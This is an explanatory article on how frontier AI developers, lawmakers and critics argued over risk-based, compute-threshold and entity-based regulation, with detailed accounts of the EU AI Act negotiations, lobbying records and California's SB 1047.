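# Frontier AI developers' positions on risk-based and deployment-focused regulation

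## Whether rules attach to uses, models or companies

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models that are among the most capable available. Their main products are general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other businesses build into their own products. Since 2021, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have been deciding what legal duties these companies should have. The companies have mostly asked for risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the expected harm increases. They want strict rules for dangerous uses or dangerous capabilities and light rules elsewhere, and they do not want a model's size alone to trigger regulation. Many civil-society groups respond that the companies are shaping the rules meant to bind them.

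A "risk-based" rule can attach to what people use an AI system for, to the model underneath it, or to the company that built the model. A developer that supports regulation in general may support one of these kinds of rule and oppose another, so its position is unclear until one knows which kind it means.

### One product, from training to use

Suppose a developer trains and tests a large language model, lets its own engineers use early versions to write code, and then sells access to the model. A software firm buys access and builds two products. A hospital uses one to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and an employer uses the other to rank job applications. Under EU law, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the two systems built on it, and the hospital and the employer are deployers, because they use a system in their own work.

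Use-based regulation applies at the far end of this chain. It might require the hospital and the employer to check their tools for errors and bias and to tell patients and applicants about the tools, and require the software firm to document what it sold. It would impose no duties on anyone if a third customer used the same model to write advertising copy.

Model-based regulation applies near the start, to models with certain properties, however people later use them. The developer might have to protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test whether the model helps people build weapons. The hospital would have no new duties.

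Entity-based regulation applies to the developer as a company, because of its size, spending or activities. It can cover how the company vets its staff, how it guards its research secrets, and what it does with models it never sells, none of which is itself a model or a use.

Rules on uses, models or companies can each be light or heavy. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) disputes the common assumption that use-based rules are lighter because they leave developers free to experiment. Its example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. It defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed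 an assessment, because the platform's algorithm determined who saw the advertisement. Use-based rules cover far more organisations than model-based rules do, and they put duties on people poorly placed to meet them. For example, a hospital has little chance of finding out whether training has left a model with a tendency to deceive its users.

### Two meanings of "deployment-focused"

Developers and their critics both refer to deployment-focused rules, a phrase with two meanings. It can mean rules for organisations that use AI in sensitive settings, such as hospitals and employers. A law on hiring software is one example, and it may place no duty on the model's developer. The phrase can also mean that a developer's duties begin when it releases a model, rather than when it trains the model or uses it internally. A law requiring developers to test models for weapons risks before every release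 fits this second meaning, even though it doesn't regulate organisations that use AI in sensitive settings.

When a rule takes effect matters because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Someone might steal it during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets. A rule that applies only after release would never cover that model.

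Existing law covers both the training and the release of models. EU duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its first large training run, and a developer that can foresee crossing the legal threshold may have to notify the Commission before training ends. California's statutory definition of a frontier developer, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, includes a company that has only started to train a large enough model.

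### Counting computation

A model-based rule needs some test for which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold: a quantity of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

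Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches an estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the American state laws set theirs at 10^26, so the model is at almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size.

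Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. When applying the formula to these models, the convention is to count only the parameters active for each token, as *UberWeb* (2026) does. A model with a trillion parameters can therefore have a smaller count than Meta's. The Commission also accepts an estimate from hardware (number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of that speed achieved), and tolerates an error of 30 percent either way.

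Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of regulators' choice to set thresholds by training compute, an indirect measure. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. A developer can easily calculate the amount of compute and estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it. Training compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms without an explicit exemption. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict what kind of advance a planned training run would bring, and prepare for it.

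Compute does not measure danger. The Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy", and Heim and Koessler want it to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. That examination would use capability thresholds, which are tested levels of dangerous ability above which a rule applies, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that capabilities track risk better than compute does and should trigger the actual safety measures. Ideally, they would limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly, but they consider today's risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

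*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, while regulators have used compute thresholds. A practical reason for the difference is that developers cannot test a model's capabilities before training it, so they would not know in advance whether a law with a capability threshold would cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such a threshold also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

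### Where the count misses

Distillation is the most direct way for a capable model to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model need not count towards the small one's total. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that other ways of shrinking a model have the same effect, so two models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

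Better algorithms weaken the threshold more gradually. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a developer could match Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP model with less than 10^25 FLOP after about fifteen months. At a factor of 60, it would take about four months.

The third gap is computation used when the model runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it works. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts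 at each question, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also finds that neither the EU threshold nor the now-revoked American federal one counts computation at run time.

Thresholds can also cover more models than the handful lawmakers intended. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

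How much these failures matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the compute threshold. If crossing it triggers only a notification and some tests, catching a harmless model imposes little burden, and the filter that Heim and Koessler describe works as intended. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because no later stage will catch it. The case for compute as a first filter is therefore a much stronger answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too much than to the complaint that they catch too little.

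Lawmakers must also decide which computation counts toward the total, such as whether to include computation spent on generating artificial training data or on failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed questions like these in July 2025, and the Commission answered several of them eleven days later. Under its rules, computation spent on generating non-public artificial data counts, even for samples the developer discards, but computation spent on failed experiments and safety tests does not. Another legislature could reasonably choose different rules, and a model might then be covered by the law in one American state but not in the next. Such concerns add to the argument for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

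### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan see these difficulties as a reason to stop defining models. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose applying frontier rules to any developer that passes a spending test. Their sample text uses an illustrative threshold of more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the models do, and that legislators with no technical training can follow it.

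They think regulating frontier AI is more like regulating banks than regulating drugs. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which works because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it ships. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so the law supervises the bank itself. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already noted that developers adjust their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say when a model counts as new. An entity-based law does not require anyone to decide this, because the company reports at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems, and reports major decisions in between. The law's other requirements are a separate choice, and could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection used at nuclear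 plants.

A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, since courts and banking regulators have long had ways of treating linked firms as one, and a frontier developer would struggle to hide the arrangement. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to cheap models from small companies, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

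Other advisers preferred to keep compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that the state's governor convened, warned that thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as headcount, might miss important companies. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) summarises the group's view that training compute may be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI agreed for now, provided that lawmakers combine compute with other measures and can update the threshold quickly. Headcount is a weaker test than research spending, so the warning only partly answers the Carnegie proposal, but a spending test would still miss a capable model that someone built cheaply. California combines the two approaches by defining a "large frontier developer" as a company that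 has both trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and taken in more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Why proportionate, and who decides what is proportionate

Cost is usually the first argument for proportionate rules. Legal advice, audits and paperwork are a heavier burden for a firm of twenty people than for one of twenty thousand, and Maldonado calls needless coverage "a compliance tax". The argument is sound, but it applies more to start-ups and to software firms in the middle of the chain than to frontier developers, which already have enough lawyers.

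A better argument for the developers themselves is that they do not control how their models are used. The company that trained the model does not know which patients the hospital sees or how the employer treats the rankings. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, so its developer may not even know who the users are. Ball notes that developers of such models often cannot monitor use, and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computation. But this lack of control is also a reason to examine a model before release, since nobody can recall it afterwards.

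Uncertainty also supports arguments on both sides. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises lawmakers to write rules they can revise and to avoid onerous ones that technical progress will make obsolete. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that researchers still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They conclude that frontier regulation should first be used to answer those questions, which favours light duties on conduct and fairly demanding disclosure duties.

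The main worry about proportionate rules concerns disclosure. A rule can be proportionate to risk only if somebody knows the risk, and for frontier models that is largely the developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public will have to rely on the companies' own research for the foreseeable future, and concede that this "may be disturbing". A company that runs the tests, interprets the results and writes its own safety framework saves money when it finds the danger to be modest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for binding federal rules, asserts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

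Developers do not necessarily gain from the lightest rule. CSET warns of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Its specific concern is that established AI companies will use rules to crowd out new competitors. A reporting duty that costs a few million dollars a year is a minor expense for a frontier developer but could put a small rival out of business.

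## The EU AI Act: whether general-purpose models count as high-risk

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and based the proposed rules on how AI systems are used. For most of the next three years, lawmakers and companies argued over how to treat general-purpose models, which aren't built for a particular use. If an employer ranked job applicants with a tool built on such a model, the model's developer could have the same duties as the firm that built the tool, lighter duties, or none, depending on the draft, and almost every draft changed those duties.

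### Four tiers and a missing purpose

The proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers. It banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. Its Annex III listed most of the high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers could sell a high-risk system only after a conformity assessment, a check, usually by the provider itself, that the system met legal requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The proposal also required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. It added no new duties for spam filters and most other software.

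A system's risk tier depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider described in the instructions and sales material. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, trace this approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020, in which risk depended on both an application's sector and its intended use. The approach works for software sold to rank job applicants, but it does not clearly assign a tier to GPT-3, a language model that could summarise, translate or classify text and that OpenAI did not sell for any particular task.

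As the Mozilla Foundation pointed out, the draft therefore exempted the developers of such models from several requirements in practice. The Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

### The Council and Parliament fill the gap differently

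The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to an EU law. Each adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Council acted first when Slovenia, its chair in late 2021, added an article on general-purpose systems, and France, the next chair, considered moving the article to a more prominent place, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). In May 2022 France proposed that developers of general-purpose systems carry out their own conformity assessments, with lighter requirements than for high-risk systems. The New Statesman reported that influential members of Parliament called this too weak and industry groups called it excessive. Brookings (2022) published a different objection, that the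 Council's draft would create legal liability for open-source developers and so might concentrate power in the large companies the draft was aimed at.

In December 2022 the Council settled on Articles 4a to 4c, which extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. The Commission would work out later how the requirements should apply, a delay that Schyns put at a year and a half or more. A developer could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

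In April 2022, Parliament's lead committees proposed a stricter approach, listing as high-risk any system whose text a reader could mistake for a person's. In March 2023, the two members steering the bill still wanted to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the entry had been removed by 26 April.

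In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that created a new category for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It placed obligations on their developers without classifying the models as high-risk. Under a new Article 28b, developers would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to involve independent experts and document the model. Developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on as well.

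### Three governments object, and the final law

By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a tiered version of Parliament's scheme, with extra duties for "very capable" foundation models, but the talks then broke down. At a Council working group on 9 November, speakers opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) says the talks broke down because Germany, France and Italy suddenly changed their position under pressure from national AI companies.

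Italy, France and Germany put their case in a non-paper, an informal document that states circulate during negotiations. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) starts from the premise that the risks lie in applications of AI, not in the technology itself. It accepts rules for general-purpose systems but proposes only "mandatory self-regulation" for the models underneath, through a code of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card describing the model's abilities, limits and test results. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could consider sanctions if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct themselves during an observation period.

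Germany and France each had a national company to protect. Meyer (2023) notes in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Germany championed Aleph Alpha, a model developer backed by SAP and Bosch. In France, Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the lobbying for Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in May 2023. He had also helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that heavy rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs and liability. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on his old portfolio.

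This is good evidence of access and of a shared interest, and the governments say openly in their paper that they want European players to emerge. It does not show that Mistral changed France's position, since a government that wanted a national AI industry could have reached the same position without being asked. Voss, who had opposed the high-risk label in March, rejected the paper. He argued that even minimal self-regulation would need duties on transparency, cybersecurity and information, and that Parliament was asking for little more.

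Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It gives general-purpose models their own chapter, with two levels of duty. It includes neither the Council's extension of the high-risk rules nor the self-regulation the three governments had proposed.

At the first level, every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
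- give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The second level applies to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Developers of models in this class must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank,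 notes that the open-source exemption does not apply at this level. The rules also cover developers outside Europe, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk label still applies to systems with particular uses, so a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it for hiring or policing. The largest models carry a separate label with separate duties. Within days of the deal, an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, complained that only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models met the threshold for that label. It argued that models trained on about a tenth as much computation already posed significant safety and security risks.

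### Whether only the deployer knows the use

Developers argue most fully for putting duties further down the supply chain in papers they sent privately to officials. In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo (2023) published in TIME after a freedom of information request, with the article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, while accepting that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways.

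Google and Microsoft had the same view. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that developers of general-purpose systems would find the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that nobody could comply with any high-risk requirement without knowing a tool's purpose. The US government backed them in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces a passage from it stating that suppliers may know little about how customers later use a system.

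This is a strong argument against the Council's text. The high-risk requirements presuppose that a system has a particular purpose. For instance, a provider must check that its data represent the people on whom the system will be used. A firm that sells a tool for ranking nurses in Portugal can do that, but a developer whose model might rank nurses, write poems or sort invoices has no particular population to check against.

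Parliament's Article 28b mostly avoided this problem because its duties concerned the model in general, but the companies still objected. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), sent to negotiators that September, argues that only deployers, not model developers, can reasonably foresee many specific uses. It therefore proposes replacing "reasonably foreseeable" risks with "identified" ones.

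OpenAI's own paper gives some evidence against that claim. The company sold GPT-3 through an interface on its own servers, which let it review who signed up, monitor use and stop repeated abuse. It gave extra scrutiny to uses in law, medicine and finance. It would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, though it might support one who used it to draft the job advertisement. A developer that can write this rule has foreseen that its model could be used in hiring. It doesn't know which applicants an employer will rank, but it can test before release whether the model treats otherwise identical applications differently when the name changes.

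The deployer also has only partial control. If an employer's tool gives women lower scores, the cause might be the employer's criteria, the software firm's instructions to the model, or patterns the model learned in training. The software firm can detect the problem and may be able to reduce it by rewording the instructions. But it usually cannot inspect the training data, and its tests may stop being valid when the developer updates the model. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argued in an April 2023 brief with more than fifty signatories that the risks of general-purpose models cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer alone, and that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

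Microsoft's proposed wording would also have rewarded developers for not looking for risks, because it limited their duty to risks they had already identified. A year earlier, OpenAI had raised this concern about a different clause, in the Council's draft, which withdrew the exemption from a developer that had reason to expect misuse.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) asks lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI only when somebody deploys it in high-risk applications. It opposes thresholds based on computation, data or user numbers, partly because two models with the same training computation can have had very different safety testing. If there has to be an extra tier, the paper proposes defining it by performance tests, which it compares to crash tests for cars. Manufacturers have to submit cars for crash tests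 before they know who will drive them, so the comparison supports examining models as well as their uses. So does the paper's statement that "it is the a priori presence of harmful capabilities that drive risks". The paper objects to making tests compulsory. It proposes that voluntary codes settle the tests, and calls a general requirement for external testing unworkable.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the purest version of the argument. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he said that one cannot regulate "an engine devoid of usage". He pointed out that governments ban malware but not C, the programming language people write it in. The comparison with C leaves out what a model learns in training, which can include knowledge of biology that a novice could not get from C. The engine example is even weaker, because makers of lorry engines need EU approval for emissions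 before anyone drives the lorry.

Mistral had a better reason than OpenAI to disclaim control over downstream use, because it released open-weight models. But this lack of control also strengthens the case for duties before release.

### One hiring tool under three texts

The hiring tool makes the practical difference between the drafts easiest to see. The employer here is a private company.

| Text | Model developer | Software firm | Employer |
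|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No duties, unless it offers the model for hiring | Tests and documents the tool as a high-risk system and carries out the conformity assessment | Follows the instructions, monitors the tool and keeps its logs |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Assesses foreseeable risks with independent experts, vets its data, documents and registers the model | As in 2021, if the tool poses a significant risk of harm | Also assesses the effect on fundamental rights and consults workers' representatives |
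| Final law, 2024 | Documents the model for regulators and for the software firm; above 10^25 FLOP, also tests it for systemic risks | As in 2021 | Follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the tool and tells applicants about it |

The software firm has the heaviest obligations in every version, but the amount of help it gets varies. Under the 2021 proposal, it would have had to document a tool whose main component it could not inspect, and rely on its contract with the developer for information. The final law entitles it to documentation but does not require the developer to test specifically for bias in hiring. A developer in the systemic-risk class must consider risks to fundamental rights only where they are serious enough to spread at scale.

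Parliament proposed requiring the employer to study the tool's effect on applicants' rights. The final law requires such a study mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, so an ordinary private employer does not have to do one. Legislators later postponed the high-risk duties.

The employer might instead bypass the software firm, paste applications into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would then have to do the testing and documentation that the software firm did in the first case, probably without knowing it. The original provider must normally help by supplying information, but it need not hand over that documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its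 system into a high-risk one. This exception comes close to the disclaimer AI Now had warned about, although the developer of the underlying model must still provide information to firms that build on it.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it got

OpenAI's white paper made four requests. Perrigo compared them with the negotiating position that Parliament approved in June 2023. The comparison below uses the Act as passed in 2024.

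1. **Softer conditions for the general-purpose exemption.** OpenAI wanted developers to qualify if they excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The final law has no such exemption, because it dropped the rule that made one necessary. For the largest models, the assessments that OpenAI offered as the price of an exemption became compulsory.
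2. **No high-risk label for systems that write human-like text.** The label is absent from the Act. Labelling and disclosure rules cover such content instead, as OpenAI had suggested.
3. **Freedom to make safety updates without a new conformity assessment.** The Act contains no general exception for safety changes. It spares changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment.
4. **Narrower categories for education and employment.** Lawmakers did not adopt OpenAI's wording, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. Drafting a job advertisement, OpenAI's example, would very probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Ranking applicants would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

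OpenAI thus got its second request in full and its fourth in substance. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo about the second request. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said the exemption added by 2023 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". More broadly, he argued that the company boasted of its safety measures and asked politicians to regulate it, yet refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had since changed substantially.

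OpenAI may well have helped bring the law into line with its requests, but the documents do not show how much it contributed compared with others. It lobbied in person, with seven recorded meetings with members of Parliament in 2023. The dates give some reason to doubt its paper's influence, however. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while the high-risk label for human-like text was Parliament's idea and survived there for about six months afterwards. In December 2022 the Council also kept the sentence on expected misuse that OpenAI had asked it to delete. Others wanted the same changes as OpenAI. The industry *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), from that November, asked for an exemption for AI that does not make final decisions and credited the idea to the Czech presidency. Voss and other conservatives had their own objections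 to a broad high-risk list.

The other companies' requests had mixed results too. Microsoft wanted the Council's Articles 4a to 4c and the model rules' requirement for independent experts removed, and the final law omits both. It also asked that a provider who considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules should only have to document the reasons and show them on request; the Act requires this and an entry in a public register. But Microsoft did not get the summary of training content removed, nor did Google keep out the compute threshold. Three of the Union's largest governments failed to prevent a two-tier regime for models. Industry had most success in keeping general-purpose models from being labelled high-risk, and much less in keeping them free of binding rules.

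### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the companies won through access, and counted meetings to support this. For its first report, Schyns used records that the group Parltrack had collected from Parliament's website in January 2023. The researchers selected meetings whose title or related file mentioned AI, and used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. They found 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations had 56 percent of the meetings, and civil society had 13 percent. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

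The second report used the same method for 2023, up to 12 October. Industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings with members of Parliament (67 percent) and 84 of the 97 meetings at senior levels of the Commission (87 percent). Civil society had twelve of the Commission meetings and academics had one. Members of Parliament had the most meetings in March, 67, when the high-risk label for ChatGPT was under discussion.

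Schyns acknowledges the gaps in the data. Most members of Parliament did not have to report meetings, their assistants never did, and one political group reported none. The data hardly cover the Council, where the three governments nearly stopped the model rules.

A bigger difficulty is that "industry" had no single position on general-purpose models. Small software firms stood to take on any duties the developers avoided. The secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, a trade body, said it advised members against signing a letter for the exclusion of general-purpose AI, because they would bear the cost. The counts therefore show convincingly that companies had far more access than their critics, but not how much of that access served the developers' side of this argument.

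### Asking for licences in Washington

During these negotiations, OpenAI and Microsoft were asking American politicians for rules that sounded much stricter. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a government agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. TIME posted his testimony alongside Perrigo's article.

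Microsoft published a five-point blueprint the same month. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft’s support for the EU AI Act*, the blueprint includes a legal framework based on the "technology architecture" of AI, which means separate duties for applications, models and the data centres that run them. As part of this framework, Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models.

Licensing a model is the strongest form of model-based regulation. It is hard to reconcile with the principle that rules should address "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which Corporate Europe Observatory found in the minutes of a Microsoft meeting with the Commission that March. Under that principle, there would be nothing to license until someone had a use for the model.

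The companies could answer that the proposals concerned different models, and a company can consistently want strict rules for a few future systems and light rules for everything it sells today. OpenAI had said that GPT-3 was not high-risk, while Altman was talking about systems well beyond it. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it supported Parliament's separate category for foundation models. Microsoft's position moved the same way, and by 13 October 2023 it was telling EU governments to focus only on the most capable models on the market or expected soon.

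That answer is less convincing on the details. The month he testified, Altman called for independent audits while in Washington, then told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a warning he soon withdrew. In September Microsoft told the EU that requiring independent experts for all foundation models would be disproportionate, while noting that it had already promised to arrange outside audits of its own most capable ones. The American licensing proposal was an outline with no bill behind it, whereas Article 28b was a draft law with deadlines and fines. Supporting the outline placed no obligations on the companies, and a real licensing regime might have kept out smaller rivals.

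Mistral, one of those smaller rivals, opposed any rules on models in 2023 and then adjusted to them. In March 2025, Mensch still thought the Act was premature and too focused on technology, but he told Bertuzzi (2025) that it was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem.

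## California's SB 1047: regulating models or their misuse

In February 2024, nine months after Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI systems, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, however those models were later used, but it did not require licences. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Both houses passed a softer version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it.

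### What developers would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that 10^26 FLOP was about ten times the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day. The bill would not have covered Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July, either. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold.

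Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and how those tests accounted for changes others might later make to the model.

The bill's second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond training and evaluation. Once the model was released or in use, the developer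 had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, send the state Attorney General a signed statement each year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor annually. The bill also gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

The bill defined critical harms narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
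- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft covered harm only if it would have been much more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee pointed out that, under that test, the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that anyone with a knife could have done the same.

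The Attorney General could seek damages and court orders. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later breaches. If that computation cost $150 million, the maximum fine would be $15 million for a first breach and $45 million for a later one. The damages could be much larger than the fines.

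### From "positive safety determination" to reasonable care

The bill that senators examined in April was considerably stricter. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. A developer that could not rule this out had to adopt safeguards, including a "kill switch" that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described as covering all copies and derivative models on all computers. Developers had to certify their compliance to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

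Trade associations called the safety determination a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained. The Senate's analysts replied that the bill only required developers to decide whether they could make the determination, and that most developers probably could not. Those developers could still train their models under the safeguards. Even so, asking companies to certify the safety of a model that did not exist was an odd way to get them to use safeguards. The Assembly committee removed the determination in June. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which addressed one of the main complaints from people who release open-weight models.

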